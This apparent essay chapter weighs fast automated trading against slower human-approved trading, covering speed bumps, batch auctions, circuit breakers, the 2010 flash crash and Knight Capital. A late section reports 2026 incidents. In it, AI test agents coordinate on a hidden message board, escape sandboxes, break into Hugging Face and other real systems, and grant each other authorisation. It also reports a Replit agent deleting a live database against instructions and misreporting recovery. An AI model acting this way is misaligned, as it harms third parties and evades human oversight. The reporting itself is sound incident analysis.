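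The "enter" key was an early approval gate. It favoured the slower party, the specialists, because they controlled both the key and access to the market. Only they could see the full list of waiting orders, and everyone else had to trade through them. Their advantage came from the exchange's rules, so it was vulnerable to a rule change or a rival exchange with different rules.

In the United States, the change came with Regulation NMS, which took full effect in October 2007. It steered orders to the exchange with the best price, but protected only quotes that could be executed automatically. In *Financial Regulation and Automation Adoption*, Tremacoldi-Rossi (2021) used industry licensing records to follow the careers of more than 500,000 American financial workers. After the reform, stock traders became 10 to 20 percentage points less likely to have a job than bond traders and investment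 advisers, whose markets were much less automated.

The reform took effect just before the financial crisis, which could also explain the job losses. But the crisis hit bond traders too, and the results barely changed when Tremacoldi-Rossi left out the five biggest investment banks or all of New York. It is harder to tell how many of these jobs disappeared because people were slow. Software is also cheaper than a trader and can follow hundreds of strategies at once, so firms would have replaced some people even if speed hadn't mattered.

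Some workers gained. In areas where firms were better placed to automate, college-educated workers in the trading business saw their pay rise by about 9 percentage points relative to less educated ones, and firms wanted more people with mathematical and programming skills. People still made many of the decisions about how to trade, but increasingly did so weeks or months before the trade.

Evidence from 2020 suggests that the remaining floor traders were still useful. The New York Stock Exchange suspended floor trading that year because of the COVID-19 pandemic, and trading continued electronically. University at Buffalo's *Not so fast, robots* (2023) summarises a study of the closure by Jonathan Brogaard, Matthew Ringgenberg and Dominik Roesch in the *Journal of Finance*. They compared shares on the exchange with similar ones on the fully electronic Nasdaq, before and after the closure.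 Pricing errors on the New York exchange rose by 2 to 6%, and it became harder to trade without moving the price.

The comparison with Nasdaq removes the pandemic effects common to both exchanges, but not those that hit one exchange's companies harder. Roesch argues that the floor helped because it passed on information that electronic orders do not carry, and because clients could give a broker some freedom to choose when and how to trade. Both depend on judgement over minutes or hours, so the study does not conflict with the evidence from London. It also measures how well the market worked for everyone rather than what floor traders earned, and people who improve a market can still lose their jobs to faster competitors.

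### The slow market maker and the slow investor

How much delay costs depends on what a trader is trying to do, and the model of Budish and colleagues makes it possible to work this out for a market maker. Let R be a market maker's income from ordinary investors through the spread, and let L be its loss if snipers catch every one of its stale quotes. With N equally fast firms in the market, the profits before any costs are:

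fast market maker = R − L × (N − 1)/N

each fast sniper = L/N

slow market maker = R − L

A fast firm can choose to make markets or to snipe, so competition adjusts the spread until both pay the same. Setting the first two lines equal gives R = L, which makes the slow market maker's profit zero. For example, if L is £1,000 a day and there are ten fast firms, each has £100 a day for cables and computers. The slow market maker takes in £1,000 from investors, loses £1,000 to snipers and has nothing left to pay its staff.

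The slower firm cannot recover its losses to snipers by charging investors more, because they would then trade with a faster firm that offers a better price. Better forecasts would protect it only if they predicted the price jump before it happened, which would be a different and valuable business.

Some slow firms remain. In the London data, firms outside the top six posted 58% of the quotes that others took during races. On average, both fast and slow firms lost money on quotes taken in races and made a modest profit on those taken outside them. A slower automated firm can apparently survive on its trades outside races. A human trader could hardly do the same, because they would have to earn a salary and replace stale quotes about once a minute in every share.

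By contrast, latency arbitrage costs long-term investors little relative to their assets. Market makers recover their losses to snipers by charging everyone a wider spread, and Aquilina and colleagues estimate that this works like a tax of about 0.5 basis points, or 0.005% of the amount traded. A pension fund that trades $1 billion in a year pays about $50,000. If it owns $10 billion of shares, that is 0.0005% of its assets. Eliminating latency arbitrage would cut the cost of trading by about 17%, which large investors would notice, but the tax is too small to determine whether their investments succeed.

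The tax rate is also the same whether a fund's managers debate a purchase for a week or its AI agent buys at once, but the slower fund can miss a price rise in the meantime. If an adviser correctly forecasts that a share will rise by 2% over three months, and it rises evenly over about 410 trading hours, an hour's deliberation costs about 0.5 basis points, the same as the tax. If the forecast rests on a public announcement and the whole rise comes within a second, the hour costs the entire 2%. An advice-only investor therefore has to leave reactions to public news to others and look for opportunities that last, such as a better understanding of a company's prospects. In that kind of investing, a slightly better forecast easily makes up for the loss from delay.

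### Fixed code and AI trading agents

Most of the machines that beat human traders were not AI agents in the present sense. Tremacoldi-Rossi describes trading algorithms as reading market signals and following rules that people set in advance, after thousands of hours of development and testing. The fastest firms build the rules into hardware. A rule such as "if the futures rise by this much, buy the fund at any price below that" requires no interpretation, and the people who wrote it know what it will do.

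Language models are too slow to take part in these races. Even the fastest one in the trading test by Kang and colleagues took more than 100,000 times as long to respond as the leading firms on Eurex. High-frequency trading is therefore better evidence for the value of automation than of letting an AI decide. An advice-only actor could in principle run a high-frequency trading firm with code that an AI writes and human engineers approve before the market opens. But it could fall behind a rival that let agents rewrite their own trading code during the day.

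AI agents have also entered trading, but mostly for decisions that take minutes or days. By July 2026 brokers and start-ups were building agents that carry out trades as well as recommend them (Stenlund, *Nu kommer framtidens börshandel*, 2026). Some private investors already let agents manage real money (Small, *People Are Using AI Agents to Manage Their Investments*, 2026). Others have AI write a trading algorithm from a plain description (Hindustan Times, *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds*, 2026). Such an algorithm is a pre-authorised rule only if its owner understands what it will do, and an owner who cannot read the code may not.

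Professional investors seem more inclined to keep AI as an adviser. *Quants like Andrew Ang are making the case for AI agents* (Mannix, 2026) describes systems that analyse investments, risks and possible portfolios to support human managers. By contrast, *Aktie-vd* (Stenlund, 2026) reports that Vlad Tenev, chief executive of the broker Robinhood, expects agents to match human traders before long, though his company stands to gain if customers believe this.

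Research has yet to settle which approach earns more. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 185 studies published up to September 2026 and found 80 that tested a language-model system on the results of its own trades. Only 47 of the 80 stated what they assumed about transaction costs, and only 50 reported a proper separation in time between the data used to build a system and the data used to test it. Costs can turn a profit into a loss. At the spread of about 3 basis points in the London data, an agent that trades the full value of its portfolio once a day pays about 7.5% a year. Testing a system on past prices it has already seen may also make it look more profitable than it is. The survey lists delay and the effect of the agents' own orders on prices among the main obstacles for these agents.

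For a private investor, an agent's real speed advantage may be that it watches the market all the time. Even with an excellent AI adviser, a person sleeps, works and goes on holiday, and may read a warning eight hours late. A standing order to sell if the price falls below a set level lets the investor avoid part of that delay without handing the decision to an agent. But the order would also sell during a brief, meaningless dip, when an agent or an attentive person might have checked the news first.

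## Speed bumps, batch auctions and trading halts

Aquilina and colleagues trace the races over stale quotes to two exchange rules that survive from the trading floor. Exchanges treat time as infinitely divisible, and they handle requests one at a time. A lead of a few microseconds made no difference between people on a trading floor, but computers apply both rules literally. Exchanges and regulators can change the rules so that speed matters less. A *speed bump* briefly delays incoming orders, a *batch auction* collects the orders from a short interval and settles them together, and a *circuit breaker* stops trading for everyone when prices cross a set limit. Most of these delays are far too short for a person to use.

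### IEX's 350 microseconds

The American exchange IEX sends every incoming order through a 38-mile coil of optical fibre, which delays it by 350 microseconds. The coil alone would change nothing. A sniper's order and a market maker's cancellation would both arrive 350 microseconds later, in the same sequence as before. The protection comes from what IEX's computers do in the meantime. Rosenbaum (2026), in *Citadel Securities LLC v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission*, writing for a federal appeals court, describes how it works:

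1. A share's price begins to move on another exchange.
2. The news reaches IEX without passing through the coil. Between the exchanges' data centres in New Jersey, it takes 185 to 341 microseconds.
3. A fast trader sees the same move and sends IEX an order at the old price.
4. While that order is in the coil, IEX's software detects the move and reprices or cancels the stale quote.
5. The order arrives and finds nothing to snipe.

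The coil delays orders by 350 microseconds, slightly longer than news of the price change takes to reach IEX on the slowest of these routes. Even a trader who learned of the change instantly could therefore not get an order to IEX before the news arrived.

The delay protects resting orders without requiring their owners to be fast. The SEC, the US securities regulator, explained in 2020 that it gives IEX time to update *pegged* orders, whose prices follow the best price on the other exchanges. A person can leave such an order unattended because IEX's software updates it by a formula published in advance, in effect running a rule the customer has pre-authorised. The person still can't win a race to take someone else's quote, since 350 microseconds is less than a five-hundredth of a human reaction time.

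IEX's own data suggest that the software picks the right moments. In the share market, 24% of trading on IEX took place while its signal of an imminent price change was on, although the signal was on for only 0.007% of the trading day, or about 1.6 seconds. Ordinary investors are very unlikely to have concentrated their trades in those moments by chance.

Bad weather provides better evidence that speed gaps raise trading costs. Rain and snow can disrupt the microwave links between Chicago and New York, and the fastest traders then temporarily lose their lead. In a 2020 study of these disruptions, Andriy Shkilko and Konstantin Sokolov found that market makers lost less to better-informed traders and that trading became cheaper. Because traders don't choose the weather, the study avoids a common problem in research on exchanges, which is that customers choose where to trade. However, the fastest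 firms lost their lead everywhere in these episodes, and a speed bump on one exchange has a smaller effect.

IEX remains fairly small ten years after it became an exchange. OCC (2026), the clearing house for US options, put IEX at just over 4% of all US share trading in the third quarter of 2026.

### Disputes over who gets the protection

IEX needed the regulator's help to run an exchange with a built-in delay. American rules protect a quote from being bypassed for a worse price elsewhere only if the quote is immediately available, and IEX's quotes might not have qualified because its coil of cable delayed access to them. The SEC received 474 comments on IEX's application before approving it in 2016. According to FindKnowDo's *SEC Approves IEX's Registration as National Securities Exchange, Updates Automated Trading Interpretation*, the SEC reinterpreted "immediate" to allow a deliberate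 delay too short to frustrate the rule's purpose.

The latest dispute concerns options, which are contracts that give the right to buy or sell a share at a set price. US exchanges list about 1.5 million options, compared with about 11,000 shares, and one change in a share's price can force a market maker to update thousands of quotes. One market maker told the SEC that it spent at least $10 million a year to reduce its losses to snipers. Another said the cost of the speed race had driven it out of the business.

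In 2025 the SEC allowed IEX to open an options exchange with the same delay and a tool that reprices or cancels market makers' stale quotes. Citadel Securities, which handles about 30% of American options volume, challenged the approval in court. It objected that the tool withdraws a quote when the coming price change would hurt the market maker, but leaves it in place when the change would make the trade more profitable. Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Challenge to IEX Options Venue Draws 11th Cir. Scrutiny* (2026) quotes Citadel's lawyer complaining of discrimination "in favor of one sophisticated set of market participants".

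The court rejected the challenge on 29 May 2026. Rosenbaum accepted that the tool treats market makers differently, but found that the SEC could reasonably consider this fair. Market makers must quote continuously across a huge number of options, and protecting them should bring better prices for everyone except the snipers. Courts defer heavily to the SEC on such questions, so the ruling doesn't establish that the tool will work. IEX's options exchange opened on 2 October 2026, so there is no good evidence yet of its effects.

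Some proposed delays favoured market makers more openly. Markets Media's *SEC Approves CSX Speed Bump* (2017) describes a Chicago Stock Exchange plan to delay all incoming messages by 350 microseconds, except new quotes and cancellations from a special class of market makers. Those firms could have seen prices move elsewhere and withdrawn their offers while a customer's order was still waiting. The SEC approved a two-year trial but suspended its approval within days, and the delay never took effect. In 2020 the SEC rejected a similar plan from another exchange, Cboe EDGA.

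In 2015, Canada's Alpha exchange introduced an asymmetric delay. It added a wait of one to three milliseconds to orders that would trade immediately, but exempted certain orders that only added quotes. Haoming Chen and colleagues found that market makers on Alpha earned more but that the market as a whole became worse for investors. An asymmetric delay can thus give traders selected by the exchange a speed advantage that anyone with enough money could otherwise compete for.

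### How a batch auction changes the contest

With speed bumps, the first order to arrive still wins. The frequent batch auctions that Budish and colleagues proposed instead settle all the orders from an interval at a single price.

Suppose a market maker is offering 1,000 shares at $100.00 when public news raises their value to $100.10. Three firms try to buy all 1,000 before the market maker can cancel:

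| Firm | Order arrives after | Highest price it will pay |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 microseconds | $100.02 |
| B | 40 microseconds | $100.06 |
| C | 30 milliseconds | $100.09 |

In a continuous market, firm A gets the shares at $100.00. It makes $100 and the market maker loses $100. Firm C would have paid more, but its order arrives too late.

In a batch auction, the exchange sets a price at which buyers want exactly the 1,000 shares on offer. At $100.06 both B and C want them, and above $100.09 nobody does, so the price must lie between the two. If the exchange takes the midpoint, C buys at $100.075 and makes $25, and the market maker recovers $75 of the $100 it would have lost. Firms A and B would learn to bid higher, which would push the price towards $100.10 and leave almost nothing to snipe. The market maker loses nothing if its cancellation arrives before the interval ends.

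Speed still matters if the news comes just before an auction closes. For a trader who takes time d to respond, in auctions held every τ, the chance of missing the next auction is

d/τ, or 1 if d is longer than τ

When auctions run every second, a firm that is 10 microseconds slower than its rivals misses only one in 100,000 of the auctions they reach in time. A person who reacts in 0.2 seconds misses one in five, and a person who needs 30 seconds to read an adviser's forecast misses them all. If auctions ran every five minutes, the person reading the forecast would miss only one in ten and could compete in the others on the quality of the forecast.

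A batch auction is therefore the only one of these devices that could let people compete on judgement in ordinary trading, but the interval between auctions would have to be far longer than a second. Everyone would then wait minutes to trade, and investors who wanted to sell quickly would risk a price change in the meantime. Exchanges have not moved steadily in this direction either. Taiwan's stock exchange held auctions every few seconds for years, then switched to continuous trading in March 2020. Aquilina and colleagues expect ending latency arbitrage to reduce trading costs by 17%, but they calculated that figure from London's continuous market and did not observe it in a market that uses auctions.

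### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The best-known trading halt of the era of automated trading lasted five seconds, during the *flash crash*, when American share prices fell by more than 5% in about five minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures, published a joint report on the crash in September 2010.

At 2:32 p.m., on a day when markets were already falling, a mutual fund began to sell 75,000 E-Minis, S&P 500 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion in total. MacKenzie (2015), in *Mechanizing the Merc*, points out that fifteen years earlier the fund would have had to telephone a member firm, whose broker would have shouted the order to hundreds of traders in a pit. This time it used an algorithm. According to the regulators, the algorithm was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless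 of price or time, so it sold faster when trading was heavier.

High-frequency firms bought many of the contracts at first. At about 2:41 they started selling as well, and there were too few other buyers. The firms passed contracts rapidly among themselves, which raised the volume and made the fund's algorithm sell even faster. Despite the high volume, hardly anyone wanted to keep what they bought. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, the high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200.

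At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in E-Minis for five seconds. The regulators found that selling pressure eased and buying interest grew during the pause. When trading resumed, prices steadied and soon began to rise.

The share markets had no equivalent pause. MacKenzie describes how falling prices triggered risk limits built into many trading algorithms, while human supervisors switched others off. In both cases, the programs tried to sell what they held, cancelled their remaining orders and stopped trading. Some order books emptied except for *stub quotes*, offers at absurd prices that nobody expects to use. Shares in the consultancy Accenture fell from about $40 to one cent, and shares in the auction house Sotheby's jumped from $34 to $99,999.99. At one point the fall had wiped out around $1 trillion of market value, according to *The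 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash* (2020), a review by SIFMA, a trade association for securities firms. By about 3 p.m. traders had stopped to check their data, and most prices had returned to normal. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier.

The fund's algorithm was a pre-authorised rule, in the terms used for advice-only actors. People had chosen how it would respond to volume, but apparently had not foreseen that other machines could inflate that volume. People who switched off trading programs could stop their own firms' losses, but this also removed buyers the market needed.

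How much the pause helped is less clear. CME Group (2010), which owns the Chicago exchange, urged regulators to adopt similar pauses and uniform price limits across markets. In a separate account, CME Group notes that futures and shares fell together until the pause, after which the futures stopped falling but the shares did not. This suggests that the pause helped, but the company was defending its own safeguard. Share prices also tend to follow the futures, so they might have fallen for a little longer even if something other than the pause had stopped the futures from falling. And a safeguard that operates only after a steep drop will often come just before a rebound, whether or not it causes one. Still, the recovery came right after the five-second pause, which makes it likely that the pause helped.

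### Halts that last for minutes

American regulators responded to the flash crash with a rule for single shares called *limit up-limit down* (SEC, 2024). The rule bars trades outside a moving band around a share's average price over the previous five minutes. The band is 5% either way for most large companies during most of the day, and 10% for most smaller ones. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. The SEC approved the rule in 2012, at first as a trial. The LULD Operating Committee's *LULD 2025 Annual Report* found no need to adjust the bands.

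A separate breaker covers the whole market. If the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, all American share trading stops for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% brings another 15-minute halt, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The two shorter halts don't apply after 3:25 p.m. The 7% limit stopped trading on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th of March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. On the 16th the index went on to close 12% down. A halt gives people time to reconsider, but they may well keep selling, as they often had good reason to do that month.

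South Korea has recently used its circuit breaker more than any other large market. The breaker stops trading for 20 minutes when the KOSPI index has been down by more than 8% for a full minute. Herald Business' *5 of 11 all-time circuit breakers triggered in 2026 alone* (2026) reports the fifth halt of that year and the eleventh ever. One of the year's halts came on 28 July, after investors sold chip-makers' shares over doubts about technology companies' spending, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). Korea Exchange's rules for KOSDAQ, its market for smaller companies, let traders cancel orders during a halt but not place new ones, so a slow trader can withdraw an outdated quote before a faster one can trade against it.

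Korea also has a device, the "sidecar", that treats people and machines differently. When futures prices move sharply, it stops program trading for five minutes but leaves the rest of the market open. investingLive's *KOSPI sidecar triggered as futures surge 5% on Wall Street rally* (2026) describes its use in May 2026, after futures on the KOSPI 200 index rose 5%. Of these devices, the sidecar comes closest to what an advice-only actor would want, because people can keep trading while some of their automated rivals have to wait. But it applies to algorithmic and basket trades linked to futures, so an AI agent that bought one stock at a time would probably not be covered.

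The delays differ enormously in what they allow a person to do:

| Device | Length | What a person can do in that time |
|---|---|---|
| IEX's speed bump | 350 microseconds | Nothing |
| One-second batch auction | Up to 1 second | React to a simple signal, if it comes early enough |
| Chicago futures pause, 2010 | 5 seconds | Notice that trading has stopped |
| US single-share pause | 5 minutes | Check the news and reconsider an order |
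| US market-wide halt | 15 minutes | Read an adviser's analysis and discuss it |
| Korean market-wide halt | 20 minutes | The same, with more time to check |

Halts lasting minutes give people time to compete with machines, whereas microsecond delays only reduce speed advantages among the machines. But long halts are rare. Korea's five totaled 100 minutes, and the rest of the time human traders were as slow as ever compared with the machines. Autonomous rivals can also use a halt, but the advice-only trader gains more, because a few extra minutes add little for a program that has already finished calculating.

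### Why China dropped its breaker

A badly designed halt can make a panic worse. On 4 January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that halted trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 index of large companies moved by 5% and closed the market for the day if it moved by 7%. The market fell through both limits that day and again on 7 January, when trading ended less than half an hour after opening. The regulator suspended the breaker from the following day.

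With only two percentage points between the limits, anyone still holding shares after the first halt had reason to sell before the second one prevented it. China's regulator acknowledged this "magnet effect", in which a limit draws prices towards it. The American limits are further apart, at 7%, 13% and 20%, which gives trading more room to settle after the first halt. Fear of a halt could still speed up selling as losses approach 7%, but the four American halts of March 2020 are too few to show how large that effect is.

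### What these rules depend on

A delay works only if orders have to pass through a venue that can impose it. IEX can slow every order it receives, but the United States has 29 registered securities exchanges, and a trader who dislikes the delay can often trade elsewhere. In the flash crash, trading paused in Chicago while shares went on trading in New Jersey. A market-wide halt therefore needs an authority that can bind every venue, including those that would profit from staying open. In 2026, as some exchanges prepared to trade through the night, the SEC approved price bands for the hours between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m. According to the SEC's description of the plan, the bands are binding on every trading centre open at that time. If they were not binding, a venue that ignored them could attract the traders whom the others had stopped.

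The trigger must also be something that a machine can measure at once and that nobody can easily dispute, such as an 8% fall lasting one minute or a quote that has diverged from prices on eleven other exchanges. If the trigger were "disorderly trading", officials would have to debate whether it had been met while prices fell. Exchanges have an unusual advantage because they already record every order and can refuse any of them. Proposals to slow AI development, or to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, would need an authority that rival states accept and a way to detect secret violations.

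## Accidents at fast rivals: Knight Capital in 2012 and AI agents in 2026

An advice-only actor may hope that accidents will slow its fast rivals when no authority can. A machine that acts thousands of times before anyone checks can repeat a mistake thousands of times. This helps a slower competitor only if the damage falls mainly on the fast firm and the slower one can then take over some of its business.

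### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

Knight Capital was a market maker and broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. On 1 August 2012 its software bought and sold billions of dollars' worth of shares by mistake. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, describes what went wrong.

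Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller pieces and sent them to exchanges. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter originally stopped Power Peg from sending more pieces once the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and never tested whether Power Peg still worked without it.

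In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a new trading programme for small investors at the New York Stock Exchange. Its programmers wrote new code to replace an old function, Power Peg, and reused the order marker that had once activated it. From 27 July Knight installed the new code on the router's eight servers in stages, but a technician missed one. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

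From 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 e-mails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alarms, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers worked properly, but the eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders however many shares it had already bought or sold. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of others that it didn't have.

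Senior staff saw the positions growing as soon as the market opened. The account holding them had a $2 million limit, but the monitoring screen didn't show it, and Knight had not linked the limit to any control that could stop the router. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic stop at the limit would have ended the accident almost immediately. Instead, engineers looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it had been installed correctly, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

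Power Peg was a fixed program written by Knight's own staff, in effect a pre-authorised rule they had forgotten about, and no AI made a decision that morning. An advice-only actor that runs fixed rules at machine speed could have the same accident. Slow human reaction was not the only problem, since staff had almost an hour and a half before the market opened to read an e-mail. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the event.

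Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks left test data in a live system and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't consider whether its other systems could send mistaken orders too.

### Who took over Knight and its business

Knight lost more than $460 million on the unwanted shares. Five days after the accident, Knight Capital Group (2012) announced that six financial firms had invested $400 million, which allowed it to resume normal operations immediately. The firms received 73% of the company in return, according to City AM's *Knight Capital shares tank as it secures lifeline*.

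Several of the rescuers had reason to keep Knight running. Financial Planning's *Knight's Shining Armor* reports that Knight handled 29% of American share trading by individuals, and that two of the rescuers, the brokers Stifel Nicolaus and TD Ameritrade, were its customers. Another rescuer, Getco, was a rival high-frequency market maker that merged with Knight in July 2013.

Knight did lose some business. The New York Stock Exchange said it would transfer Knight's market-making duties in more than 500 stocks. *Trading plummets at Knight Capital* (Gandel, 2012) reports that volume on Knight Match, a trading system popular with high-frequency traders, fell 44% in August. But the firms best placed to benefit were equally automated. *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (New York Times, 2012) names UBS, Citibank and Citadel as Knight's main competitors. A broker that no longer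 trusted Knight still needed its orders filled in milliseconds, which no human market maker could do. Knight's shareholders lost most of their company, but slower traders still could not return to the market.

### AI agents that left their test environments

In 2026 the accidents involved agents that chose their own actions. OpenAI was testing how well unreleased models could attack software, and ran them in *sandboxes*, isolated computers that should have had no internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models got out.

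The sandboxes could fetch software through a shared service called Artifactory. In May, agents in training began using it as a message board, leaving files there for one another to read. On 26 May, one agent made the service send a request to the internet on its behalf. By 4 July, the agents' activity had overloaded Artifactory. OpenAI's security team rebuilt it and restarted the tests, unaware that the rebuild had erased the message board. By 8 July, the agents had restored the board and their internet access.

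The test that led to the break-in had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Agents that were stuck started looking for answers on other companies' computers. On 10 July one found login credentials for Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Over the following days the agents ran their own code on dozens of its servers. Most of the agents already had the answers they needed, so the intrusion did nothing for their scores. They had read about the test's grading online and wrongly believed that an answer alone would not count.

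At one point an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems and stopped, as if at an approval gate. Another agent wrote "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline, and the hesitant agent took this as authorisation.

A team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the message board in late May, but the people who dealt with the July outage didn't know how significant this was. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, the same day that agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters, and the company linked the two incidents the next day. OpenAI had not applied the safeguards of its public products to these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

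Anthropic began checking its own tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI went public. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, the earliest in April, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing company.

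One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, and 15 real computers downloaded and ran it within about an hour. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used stolen credentials to get further into that company's systems. An older model, Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was real and kept attacking, while an unreleased research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion. The first two victims Anthropic reached had not noticed anything.

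Knight's staff could immediately see that something was wrong, because the firm was losing its own money. OpenAI took 54 days from the first unintended internet access to the alarm that led to a full investigation, and Anthropic took about three months to find its earliest case. The damage was on other organisations' computers, so the laboratories were less likely to notice it.

### What the escapes cost

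According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. Its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models does. If the system raises a serious alarm, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is false, and otherwise should pause the activity. This slows agents much less than an approval gate would, because they keep working unless something looks wrong.

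OpenAI also delayed its next model, Astra, but the escape was only part of the context. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that Astra was not involved in the break-in and that OpenAI was worried about Astra's hacking ability. The delay was short, and Astra was among the strongest public models by the end of the year.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks and stopped its cybersecurity tests while it added safeguards. The company had also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but began doing so in April, before it knew about the break-ins.

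The legal costs are still uncertain. The European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information in October and was still assessing their replies on 6 December. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that formal investigations could begin in December or January and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. The EU's AI Act exempts research, and lawyers dispute whether the Act covers accidents during testing.

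In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, demanded documents about safety incidents from both companies. Each demand was 50 pages long, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). On 26 October, the day Anthropic was presenting its planned share sale to investors, the FTC also told the company's executives to testify. Anthropic warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to its models. So far, neither regulator has imposed a fine, and the known setbacks are weeks of delay and some extra computing.

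### Accidents in ordinary business use

Companies that deploy AI have accidents too. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) found that harmful incidents had surged as more organisations used AI.

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a programming agent from the company Replit had deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin had told the agent to make no changes. After the deletion, the agent wrongly told him that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced a stricter separation between test and live databases, along with an advice-only mode in which the AI could only plan and discuss. Replit continued to sell the agent, and two months later investors valued the company at $3 billion.

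Restricting AI to advice doesn't prevent every accident. Air Canada's customer-service chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay him about C$800. The chatbot only answered a question, but no employee checked its answer before Moffatt relied on it.

### Growth against the risk of ruin

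Even accidents that destroy a firm may not be enough to make caution pay. If a firm grows by a share g each year and has a yearly chance p of ruin, its expected size after n years, as a multiple of its starting size, is

[(1 + g) × (1 − p)]ⁿ

Suppose a fast firm grows by 20% a year with a 5% yearly chance of ruin, and a slow one grows by 10% without that risk. The fast firm has a 40% chance of failing within ten years. If it survives, it will be 6.2 times its starting size, so its expected size is still 3.7 times the start, compared with 2.6 times for the slow firm. The slow firm would have the larger expected size only if the fast firm's yearly risk of ruin exceeded 8.3%.

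Expected size is the right measure for an investor who can spread money over many such firms, but a state, or a founder with one company, may reasonably care more about survival. Against a single fast rival, the slow firm has a 40% chance of being the only one left after ten years, and a 60% chance of being less than half its rival's size.

Waiting for rivals to have accidents is much less promising when there are more of them. If ten fast firms fail independently, the chance that all ten fail within ten years is about 1 in 9,000.

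| Years | Chance that a given fast firm has failed | Chance that all ten have failed | Size of a surviving fast firm relative to the slow one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 0.01% | 2.4 times |
| 25 | 72% | 4% | 9 times |
| 50 | 92% | 45% | 78 times |

The slow firm's chances improve over several decades, but it would have to stay in business against much larger competitors until then.

The assumption that rivals fail independently is a strong one, and the slow firm does better without it. If all ten rivals use the same model and it has a fatal flaw, they may fail together. If their failures are perfectly linked, the chance that none survives ten years rises to 40%. Many firms rent their models from a few developers, so some accidents could well hit several firms at once. A slow firm that uses the same model as an adviser would have to notice the bad advice in time.

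Rescues and learning help the fast firms. If an accident halves a fast firm instead of destroying it, its expected size after ten years rises from 3.7 to 4.8 times its starting size. Knight's rescue kept a fast competitor in the market even though the original shareholders lost most of their stake. Anthropic started a review two days after OpenAI's disclosure and found all three of its own cases a day later. One firm's accident may therefore make its fast rivals safer, although a firm can also learn very little from its own accident, as Knight did in 2011.

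### When the careful also pay

This example assumes that the slow firm loses nothing when a rival fails, which is often unrealistic. Suppose instead that each accident at one of the ten fast firms has a one-in-ten chance of also ruining the slow firm, and that newcomers replace the firms that fail. The slow firm's yearly risk of ruin is then almost 5%, about the same as if it had been reckless itself. Its expected size after ten years drops from 2.6 to 1.6 times its starting size.

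Being careful doesn't protect a firm from other people's accidents, though none of these events ruined the bystanders. Hugging Face had to deal with an intrusion by another company's agents. Knight's orders moved the prices of 37 stocks by more than 10%, so some other traders got worse prices. In the flash crash of 2010, automated selling affected almost everyone who held American shares.

Accidents can also lead to rules that bind careful firms. Knight paid a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of what the accident had cost, for breaking a rule on risk controls. The rule requires every broker with direct access to an exchange to maintain these controls and have its chief executive certify them each year. Brokers that had never lost control of their software had to meet the same requirements. The FTC similarly plans to send demands to more AI organisations.

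The effect of such a rule on an advice-only actor depends on what the rule covers. A requirement that people approve an agent's important actions would slow the actor's rivals and have almost no effect on the actor itself. A delay in releasing new models would affect the actor's AI adviser as much as its rivals' agents. When OpenAI held back Astra, customers who wanted only advice from it had to wait too.

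### Danzig's military version

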